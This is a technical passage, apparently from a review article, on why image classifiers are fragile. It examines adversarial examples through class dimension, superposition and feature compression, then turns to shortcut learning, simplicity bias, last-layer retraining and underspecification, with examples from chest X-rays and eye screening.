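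They collected up to a million samples and measured the dimension in two ways. The first is the participation ratio. It starts from the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation in one is uncorrelated with variation in the others, and combines them as

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, it is 3²/3 = 3. If the third variance is a tenth of the other two, it is 2.1²/2.01, or about 2.2, so weak directions count for less.

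The second method measures the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours and divides the larger by the smaller. In d dimensions, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds r is r^(−d). In 10 dimensions, 39% of the ratios are above 1.1, but in 100 dimensions fewer than one in 10,000 are. For high-dimensional sets, even a million samples are too few, so this method gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

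The table gives participation ratios. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, so the researchers could use it to score images against any phrase. They counted an image if its match with the phrase scored at least 0.6. Natural photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple caption.

| Network | Values in an image | Photographs of one class | Images the network assigns to one class |
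| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The second method gave figures for CIFAR-10 of about 20 for photographs, at least 500 for the ordinary network and about 150 for the most robust networks. The ordinary network was 94.78% accurate on unaltered pictures, but its robust accuracy was zero.

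As a control, the researchers gave CLIP a string of random letters. The set of images that CLIP matched to the string had about the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise. The enormous size of the sets is therefore not due to the variety of bedrooms.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the images a network calls cats extend in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to one of them.

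### From dimension to distance

They support the argument with a simple model, in which the class is a flat, solid d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. Its centre c is a random point in the cube, and x is a random image. Each coordinate of x and c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of 1/12. The difference x − c therefore has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 in every direction.

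In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, nothing can make up for this difference. Each of these directions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid extends towards x, and if it is large enough it covers the whole difference. ("Large enough" means that the root mean square of its radii is at least √(d/6).) The expected squared distance from x to the class is then

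(D − d) / 6

For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. For a class with d = 20, about the dimension of natural photographs, the squared distance is 3,052/6, or about 509. Spread evenly over all the values, that is a change of about 104 brightness steps out of 255 in each. For a class with d = 3,060, the squared distance is 12/6 = 2, or about 6.5 steps per value. A standard attack on CIFAR-10 may change each value by up to 8 steps, which allows a squared distance of about 3. In the model, an attack of this size could therefore reach the class with d = 3,060 but not the one with d = 20.

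The exact figure depends on the size of the ellipsoid. In the researchers' simulation, the radii were slightly too small for the simple formula, and the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

They also tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%, and both held. More robust networks had classes with fewer dimensions, and these classes were farther from random images. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional classes and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks followed the same pattern. A few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, and came from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

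### Noise in, noise out

The figure of 3,060 is less informative than it looks, because every search starts from noise. A million images of pure noise with 3,072 values each would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. A tiny change is enough to make an ordinary network classify a noise image as a cat, so the samples are still almost entirely noise, and the measurement mostly reflects the dimension of the starting points. CLIP gave the same result for the random letters as for a real phrase, as we would expect if the starting noise largely determined the number.

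The search succeeded from practically everywhere, so the images that the network classifies as cats do come close to random points all over the cube. But a set can do this without filling the cube. The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not the dimension of the set. A collection of 3,072 short line segments, one along each direction, is one-dimensional, yet its participation ratio is 3,072. Dimension in the strict mathematical sense cannot distinguish one network from another. A network's output changes continuously, so any image above the 90% threshold is surrounded by a small region of images that are also above it. The set of images above the threshold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network that has any.

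The low figures for robust networks are harder to dismiss, since those searches also began with noise and had to remove most of it. However, the test of distance against dimension is partly circular because both numbers come from the same searches. If a search barely moves from the noise, its result must be both close to it and equally high-dimensional. A separate check that started from natural photographs is more convincing. The distances were slightly smaller, but the networks ranked in much the same order.

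The comparison with people is also uneven, because the 10 to 20 dimensions describe photographs in a dataset rather than every image that a person would confidently call a cat. That larger set would include drawings, oddly coloured pictures and photographs with faint noise, and the researchers could not search it by the same method.

The results from the 18 networks also don't establish cause and effect, because none of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Adversarial training could shrink the classes and make the network robust through separate mechanisms, or robustness could shrink the classes. A better test would be to train a network to keep its classes small without using attacked pictures, and then attack it.

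Some of the study's own numbers suggest that dimension is at most part of the explanation. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, although the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. At the other end, the formula gives a squared distance of 470 for a class with 250 dimensions, far beyond the 3 that a standard attack allows. Yet one of the most robust networks still got 29% of the test pictures wrong under such an attack, including some that it would have got wrong anyway. The formula describes the distance from a random image to a randomly placed class, and real photographs may lie much closer to the wrong class than random images do. (Some researchers look for the reason inside the network, where features can overlap.)

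## Does squeezing many features into a network make it fragile?

Each layer of a neural network passes a fixed number of values to the next. If the network uses more features than a layer has values, some features have to share. In this arrangement, called superposition, the features overlap, so a change in one alters the reading of others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and suggested that it might cause adversarial examples.

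According to a second account, feature compression, a classifier is fragile because it bases its answer on only a few combinations of the input values. In both accounts, the cause is inside the network, not in the data or the geometry of the input space.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units, so that its output is a point on a plane. Each feature has a direction on the plane, and the stronger the feature is, the further it moves the point that way. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along the feature's direction. Two features can have directions at right angles, and then neither affects the reading of the other. Three can't, and the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

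f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the first feature has a strength of 1 and the others are absent, the point is (1, 0). The readings are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so activating one feature has changed the reading of each of the others by −0.5. In general, the reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (fⱼ · fᵢ)

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i, the sum covers all the other features, and fⱼ · fᵢ is the overlap between two directions (the cosine of the angle between them). The sum is called interference.

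Interference does little harm when few features are active at once. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which turns the readings above into 1, 0 and 0. They can also subtract a small constant from every reading, which removes weak positive interference. But if all three features have a strength of 1, they cancel out and every reading is zero. So superposition works only for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

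### How small overlaps add up

An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary pictures never contain. Suppose 400 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each one by 0.05. Each change shifts the target's reading by only 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.0025, but all 400 together shift it by 1.0, as much as if the target were fully present.

The linear explanation applied the same arithmetic to pixels, but it did not explain why a network would respond to faint patterns at all. Superposition may explain this, because the layer has too few dimensions to represent unrelated patterns separately.

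How much the attacker gains from interference depends on how the change is limited. If each feature may move by at most 0.05, interference raises the largest possible shift in the target from 0.05 to 1.05. The gain is much smaller if the limit is on the overall size of the change. The 400 changes have an overall size of √400 · 0.05 = 1, and a change of that size to the target alone would also shift it by 1. The best mixture of both shifts it by √2, or about 1.41 times as much. For evenly spread features, this factor is the square root of the number of features per dimension.

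That applies to a single layer. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat the attack at every layer, because the false readings from one layer are the input to the next.

### Experiments that change the overlap

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on very small networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct all 100. They controlled superposition through sparsity, since a network stores more features when each one is rarely active. They trained 30 networks, varying the share of inputs that contained a given feature from 100% down to 10%. They then attacked the networks by changing inputs by 10% of the average input size. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With an attack that targets one output at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension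 was about 0.99.

The exception was that vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, an active feature produces a negative value for its partner, and the network sets that value to zero.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse. Adversarial training made the networks more robust and reduced their superposition, and the average overlap in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. So in these small networks, when they changed either quantity, the other changed too. In the first test, though, they controlled superposition indirectly, through sparsity, which also changes the inputs on which they measured vulnerability. They argue that this should weaken the effect they found, since sparser inputs give the attack fewer active units to exploit.

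The second result has another possible explanation. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same kind of network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, while ordinary training kept all 100 when the features were sparse enough. If adversarial training works by discarding fragile features, the network has fewer features to store, and the lower superposition could be a by-product of robustness instead of its cause. However, the set-up made this outcome likely, because with the sparsest inputs the attack could make a change of about 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2.

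In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task whose data contain no fragile clues. Each input lists amounts of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could recompute the right answer after every attack and count only the attacks that left it unchanged.

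When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell steeply:

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

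The number of classes alone cannot explain this. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In another test, when the researchers kept one class at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

They also derived the best attack. To raise the score of class k over class j, it should change each input value in proportion to

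vᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)

where vᵢ is the direction in which input value i moves the layer's output, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations scored 0. This is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient that the attack follows. The result was about the same in a version that sets negative outputs to zero.

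### Why the same attack would work on another network

The formula depends only on the overlaps between feature directions. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the overlaps are the same and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly.

The researchers varied how often the evidence for different classes appeared together. When the classes appeared independently, each network arranged them differently, and attacks transferred between networks only 5% of the time. When classes occurred in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, separately trained networks learned almost the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98%.

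Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same informative patterns. If overlap between features is the cause instead, attacks transfer because correlations in the data give different networks the same overlaps, and the patterns the attacker changes need not be evidence for the wrong answer.

### Superposition in image networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a practical network, so researchers can only estimate how much the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features out of a long list. They expected larger errors in the rebuilt output where there was more superposition. They tested versions of ResNet18, an image network, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. For the same number of active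 features, the more robust versions had lower errors.

This experiment changed robustness and measured superposition only by proxy. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the lower errors, but another possible reason is that adversarial training might make a layer's output less varied, and so easier to rebuild by any method. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether robustness changed as a result, which is the test that matters for explaining adversarial examples.

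They also found that attacked pictures activated more features. In the last stage of the network, a many-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that the attacker exploits many overlaps at once, but it is only a correlation.

A different measure gave a more complicated answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated the effective number of features as

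F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity. If 100 features are equally active, F is 100, and if one feature accounts for nearly all the activity, F is close to 1. Adversarial training reduced F on complex tasks or in small networks, but on simple tasks with ample room it could increase F while still improving robustness. ImageNet is a complex task, so this may be compatible with the ResNet18 result. It does contradict the simple claim that networks become robust by reducing superposition. A robust network might still store more features in a less harmful arrangement, which F would not detect.

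Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition in an image network, though only near the output. They trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, on CIFAR-10 and other image collections. Before the final step they inserted a narrow layer, whose width controls how much the ten class directions overlap. They checked whether the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that made the network label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

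The overlaps made much less difference to how often attacks succeeded. These are the results for perturbations of up to 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Average overlap between classes | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues take the nearly constant last column as evidence that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures did fall along with ordinary accuracy. But the table also includes a result that the superposition account doesn't easily explain. A layer with ten dimensions has room for all ten classes, and their average overlap there was only 0.12, yet only about 15% of the pictures that network had classified correctly survived the attack, compared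 with 20% for the network with the most overlap.

The earlier layers may be responsible, because the intervention did not touch any superposition there. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) points out that this analysis defined features only at the output and did not recover those in the intermediate layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

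### A classifier that reads too little

Feature compression is easiest to see in a linear case. Suppose a picture has 10,000 values, all 0 for a typical healthy eye and all 1 for a typical diseased one. The distance between the two pictures is √10,000 = 100. If a classifier chooses the nearer of the two, its answer for a typical picture changes only after the picture moves a distance of 50, which means changing every value by 0.5.

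Now take a classifier that reads only the first value and answers "diseased" if it is above 0.5. It also gets both pictures right, but an attacker can reverse its answer by changing that one value by just over 0.5, a hundredth of the distance. The other 9,999 values still point to the right diagnosis, but the classifier ignores them. (This also means that the pictures it would call diseased extend in nearly every direction, much as Salvatore and colleagues found for real networks.)

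A real network combines many values rather than relying on a single pixel. If a linear classifier's weights point at an angle θ to the line between the two pictures, an attacker has to move a picture only |cos θ| times as far as they would to fool the best classifier. For the classifier that reads one value, |cos θ| is 1/√10,000, or 1/100.

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) had already proposed the general idea, pointing out that a network for handwritten digits reduces 784 pixel values to ten outputs. Gao, Lu and colleagues developed it in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). They proved that, for particular kinds of network, robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of input values. For a fundus photograph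 with 268,203 values, that is 1/518.

In one of their theorems, every input is a sum of d random patterns, each with a plus or minus sign, and the label is the sign of the last pattern. A linear network that gives exactly the right output for all 2^d inputs can't respond to the other patterns, so it must ignore everything the last pattern has in common with them. That leaves only one direction out of d, and typically only about 1/√d of the last pattern lies along it. The network is fragile because it has removed all the interference, which is almost the reverse of what happens in superposition.

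The researchers trained linear networks on inputs of this kind, each with 12 values. To fool the 18 networks that closely met the theorem's conditions, an attacker had to change an input by an average of 36% of the distance that the best classifier would tolerate, compared with the 33% that the theory predicted.

### How far the bound reaches

The proofs of the 1/√d bound cover linear networks with two or more layers that fit random data exactly. For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues analyse behaviour near a single picture, and they get the same factor only by assuming that the network's gradients and the difference between the classes are independent random directions. A trained network's gradients need not be random in this way, so the bound describes the worst case rather than how fragile a typical network is.

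The "best possible classifier" in the proofs compares an input with all the examples and chooses the nearest. For the random patterns, it would need a list of 2^d examples. Its existence proves that a robust classifier is possible for this data, but not that training could find one.

Gao and colleagues took four ImageNet photographs of English springer spaniels and found the closest photograph of an Afghan hound to each. They used half the distance between the two as the best possible robustness. Going by the sizes they report, a standard network, Inception-ResNet-v2, changed its answer to "Afghan hound" after perturbations of 5.9% to 7.2% of that half-distance. Their theory had predicted 3.5% to 8.1%. The network was therefore about 15 times as fragile as the ideal, far less than the factor of 518 that 1/√d would give for colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels.

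Four pictures of one breed are very little evidence, and the ideal distance is also questionable because a photograph of a hound in the same pose as the spaniel might be much closer than any in the collection. Gao and colleagues recognised this problem with digits, where a 1 and a 7 may differ mainly in position or handwriting, so they made each 1 by erasing part of a 7. The attacks needed 25% to 82% of the ideal distance calculated from these closer pairs. This gap was much smaller than for the dogs, although smaller attacks might also have worked.

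The title of the same team's two-page version, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), better matches this evidence.

### Is the cause in the data or in the network?

Ziqing Lu, one of the lead researchers, said in a University of Iowa (2026) announcement that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data". In the example with 10,000 values, however, the first value predicts the disease and a small change can reverse it, so it meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature. The two accounts match on what the attacker changes but differ on the remedy. Gao and colleagues regard such a feature as one part of a robust feature. In their view, removing it from the data would discard useful evidence, and the network should instead learn to use the other parts too.

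The superposition explanation conflicts more directly with the view that the fragile patterns are real properties of the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network stores it. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the answer, and fragile in one that does not.

This account has the most difficulty explaining how networks learned to recognise real animals from perturbed pictures with wrong labels. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping combinations of useful features. But suppose a perturbation makes a network answer "deer" by activating patterns that have nothing to do with deer. A new network trained on it would learn to associate those patterns with the label "deer", but real photographs of deer would lack them. The new network could still recognise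 some deer if it happened to develop the same overlaps as the first. If it recognised deer without those overlaps, the perturbations must contain real evidence of deer, as Ilyas and colleagues argue.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding two kinds of faint pattern to a set of fundus photographs. One kind would appear more often in diseased eyes, and the other equally often in diseased and healthy eyes. A second task, such as naming the patterns, would make the network store both kinds. Researchers would train networks with different amounts of overlap between features in every layer, check that all the networks had learned the same patterns, and attack each network.

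If the cause is in the data, the attacks should mainly change the patterns that go with the disease, and should keep working when the features no longer overlap. If the cause is superposition, the attacks should also change irrelevant patterns, and should become much weaker as the overlap disappears. Another test is to train new networks on the attacked photographs, with the wrong diagnoses as labels. The networks should learn little about real disease from perturbations made of irrelevant patterns. The main obstacle is controlling the overlap in every layer, which Gorton and Lewis could not do in ResNet18 and which Stevinson and colleagues managed only just before the output.

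## Why does training settle on features nobody intended?

Most of the failures described so far require someone to compute a perturbation. But a network can also fail because a hospital has bought a different camera or treats sicker patients. Researchers have identified three causes of such failures. The training data may contain a feature that predicts the label for reasons unrelated to the task. Training may favour simple features even when complicated ones are more reliable. Or several features may fit the data equally well, so that which one a network uses depends on chance.

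### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions, such as those of everyday use. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could fit these pictures with at least three rules, going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

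The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned their locations. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people cared about shape.

An ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut like this. It is usually a random sample from the same collection as the training set, so a feature that predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. To find one, researchers need test pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures.

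The same thing happens with real photographs. Most photographs of cows also show grass, and networks that recognise cows in a pasture can miss a cow on a beach. A green hillside with no animals on it may come out as a flock of sheep. (Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of the walls, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint.)

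A feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse it, and a shortcut if it stops predicting the label in the conditions people care about. A feature can be either, both or neither, as these examples from eye screening show. All except the haemorrhage are hypothetical.

| | Predicts disease everywhere | Predicts disease only in the training hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small perturbation cannot reverse it | A dark haemorrhage | A label printed in the corner |
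| A small perturbation can reverse it | A faint texture that the disease causes | The faint noise pattern of one camera |

Adversarial training discourages the features in the bottom row. It does not stop a model from relying on the printed label, which is large and plainly visible, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by only one step cannot add or remove it. Geirhos and colleagues, however, treat an attack as one more kind of unfamiliar condition, and so regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcuts.

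### A hospital in the chest X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

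Even the AUC of 0.931 on the mixture of both sources was misleading. When the researchers tested the network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did better on the mixture because knowing where an X-ray came from also helps there.

To see how much knowing the hospital helps, the researchers tried a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is the average of the sensitivity and the specificity. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH supplied 79.9% of the X-rays without pneumonia, which gives an AUC of about 0.857 for the whole collection. On the test set, the rule scored 0.861.

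A network can easily learn to identify where an X-ray was taken. One trained by Zech and colleagues was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The labels marking the patient's left or right side had a particularly strong influence on its predictions, and Geirhos and colleagues mention a metal token specific to one hospital system.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, so the researchers also manipulated the data. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying the rate at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the AUC rose on new X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana.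 The evidence from Indiana is thin, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the researchers had changed only the link between hospital and disease, and performance changed as expected if the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

Using the hospital to predict pneumonia lowered the network's loss. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. The shadow multiplies those odds by ten, which gives a probability of 84%. At NIH, the same shadow gives a probability of only 11%. A network that ignores the hospital must give both patients the same probability, so its average loss will be higher. As long as the lungs alone leave the diagnosis uncertain, training will favour any feature that identifies the hospital.

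### When a simple feature beats a better one

Networks also take shortcuts when the intended feature alone would have been enough. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attribute this to a preference for simple features. They measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. If every diseased eye scores above zero on some feature and every healthy eye scores below, one cut is enough. If diseased and healthy eyes alternate in five bands along the scale, the classifier needs four cuts. The banded feature is more complex, though it predicts the diagnosis just as well.

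The researchers made pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck. A network trained only on the photographs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy. But when the researchers trained four well-known network designs on the complete pictures, all four reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone. The researchers confirmed this by replacing one half of each test picture with the same half of another picture, chosen at random. Shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference to the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the digits lowered their accuracy to chance.

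This preference is harmless as long as the digit is perfectly reliable. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the class less reliably than the complex ones. Each example consisted of 50 numbers. A single threshold on one of them separated the classes, except in a tenth of the examples, where that number carried no information. A classifier that used only this number could therefore be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly, but the class alternated across seven bands of values.

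Networks trained on the 49 complex features alone were 100% accurate on new examples. When Shah and colleagues included the simple feature, accuracy fell to about 95%. Shuffling the simple feature between examples then lowered accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the others had no effect. Trying six network sizes and searching through combinations of four training settings did not change the result. The networks were between 98% and 99.9% accurate on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the cases that couldn't be classified correctly from the simple feature, instead of learning the bands.

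The rule for updating weights may explain why training favors simple features. A feature gains weight if its value tends to be higher in one class than in the other. If the classes alternate in bands along the feature, the high and low values largely cancel out. For example, suppose a feature has three bands, with a value of always 0 in one class and −1 or +1 equally often in the other. Raising its weight in a plain weighted sum helps with half of the second class and does equal harm on the other half, so on average nothing pushes the weight up or down. The feature becomes useful only after the network has combined several units in the right way. By then, a simpler feature has already removed most of the loss, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

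Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. The weights on the simple feature grew, while those on a three-band feature hardly moved from their random starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to data with any number of additional complex features. They also found that networks trained on two sets of real photographs depended on only a few combinations of the input values.

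A feature can be simple in this sense without being obvious to a person. A colour cast is simple because a weighted sum of pixel values can measure it, and so is the total of the 10,000 faint clues in Tsipras and colleagues' model. A microaneurysm is not simple, even though an ophthalmologist can point to one, because it may be almost anywhere on the retina and no fixed weighting of the pixels will find it. So the preference for simple features is compatible with the evidence that networks rely on patterns too faint to see.

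Ignoring complex features would also make networks easier to attack. In the task with 50 numbers, a classifier that used all of them could tolerate a perturbation about seven times (√50) as large as a classifier that used only one could, by the same arithmetic as in the feature-compression account. When Shah and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would fool a network on all the digit-and-vehicle pictures, 99.3% of the perturbation was in the digits. Adversarial training made their networks somewhat more robust, but the networks still ignored the complex features.

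### Learned but not used

The relative difficulty of the features also mattered in later experiments. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes networks trained on images whose top and bottom halves came from different collections. The top half was an unintended clue that always matched the label. When the researchers then blacked out the top half, accuracy stayed above 98% if that half had been harder to learn than the bottom, but fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, if it had been easier.

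But a network may learn a feature without using it much. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished learning a feature from using it. They trained networks to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which other researchers had pasted the birds onto backgrounds of land or water. They then tested the networks on all four combinations of bird and background, and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey. The table gives accuracy for the group on which each network did worst.

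| Training birds on the matching background | Test birds on land or water | Test birds on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row had never seen a water bird on land or a land bird on water, and it went badly wrong when it did. Without a background to mislead it, it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures. It had learned about birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. (All these networks started from ImageNet parameters, which may already have included features for birds.)

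Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept every layer except the last, which they replaced with one trained on a small set of pictures in which bird and background were unrelated. This method matched or outperformed the best existing ones and takes very little computation. For eye screening, the equivalent would be to retrain the last layer on a small set of photographs in which camera and disease are unrelated. But someone has to suspect that the network relies on differences between cameras before they can assemble that set.

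The researchers also returned to Shah and colleagues' pictures with two halves. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks got every picture wrong in at least one of the groups where the halves disagreed, as Shah and colleagues' results would suggest. Yet a new last layer could often recover the information in the bottom half, except when the pictures combined digits with cars and trucks, as in the original experiment. If the digit was wrong in even 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicles too. The networks in the original experiment may thus have ignored the vehicles because two unusual conditions held at once: the digit was perfectly reliable, and it was far easier to learn.

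According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), an unintended feature can substantially delay learning of the intended one even when it is only slightly simpler. Networks also keep the unintended feature after they have learned the intended one well. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks that used a simple feature only for the groups of pictures that had it in training, and relied on the object itself for the rest.

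The preference for simple features also depends on how training updates the parameters. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary gradient descent with Adam, a popular alternative. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the network is slow to learn a feature with a weak gradient. Adam divides each step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so a parameter with a small but steady gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient. For artificial data with one simple and one complex feature, the paper proves that a network trained with gradient descent relies on the simple feature alone, while one trained with a simplified version of Adam learns both.

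They then trained networks on the images that paired digits with cars and trucks, with a digit that matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy in the worst group was 0.8% with gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. A new last layer raised it to 71.0% and 84.7%, respectively. Adam evidently weakens the preference for simple features but doesn't remove it. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported that networks learned the bottom half of the image, which shows the car or truck, well when the digit was equally reliable, so other details of training must matter too. Vasudeva and colleagues add that a preference for simple features can help on new data of the same kind as the training data.

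### Ten networks and an unfamiliar camera

If two features are about equally simple and equally reliable, neither the loss nor a preference for simplicity determines which one a network will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this situation. For a network f, let

R(f) = E[ ℓ( f(x), y ) ]

be its expected loss, where the average is over the population from which both the training and the test photographs come. Let F* be the set of all networks that a training procedure could return and whose R(f) is close to the lowest possible. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many different networks.

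This is harmless if the networks in F* also give the same outputs on the photographs that people care about, but it is a problem if their outputs differ on photographs from a different population. Training and testing both depend only on R(f), which is nearly the same for every network in F*, so the procedure returns an arbitrary member of the set. F* may include a network that would work well in the new clinic, but nothing in the procedure favors it.

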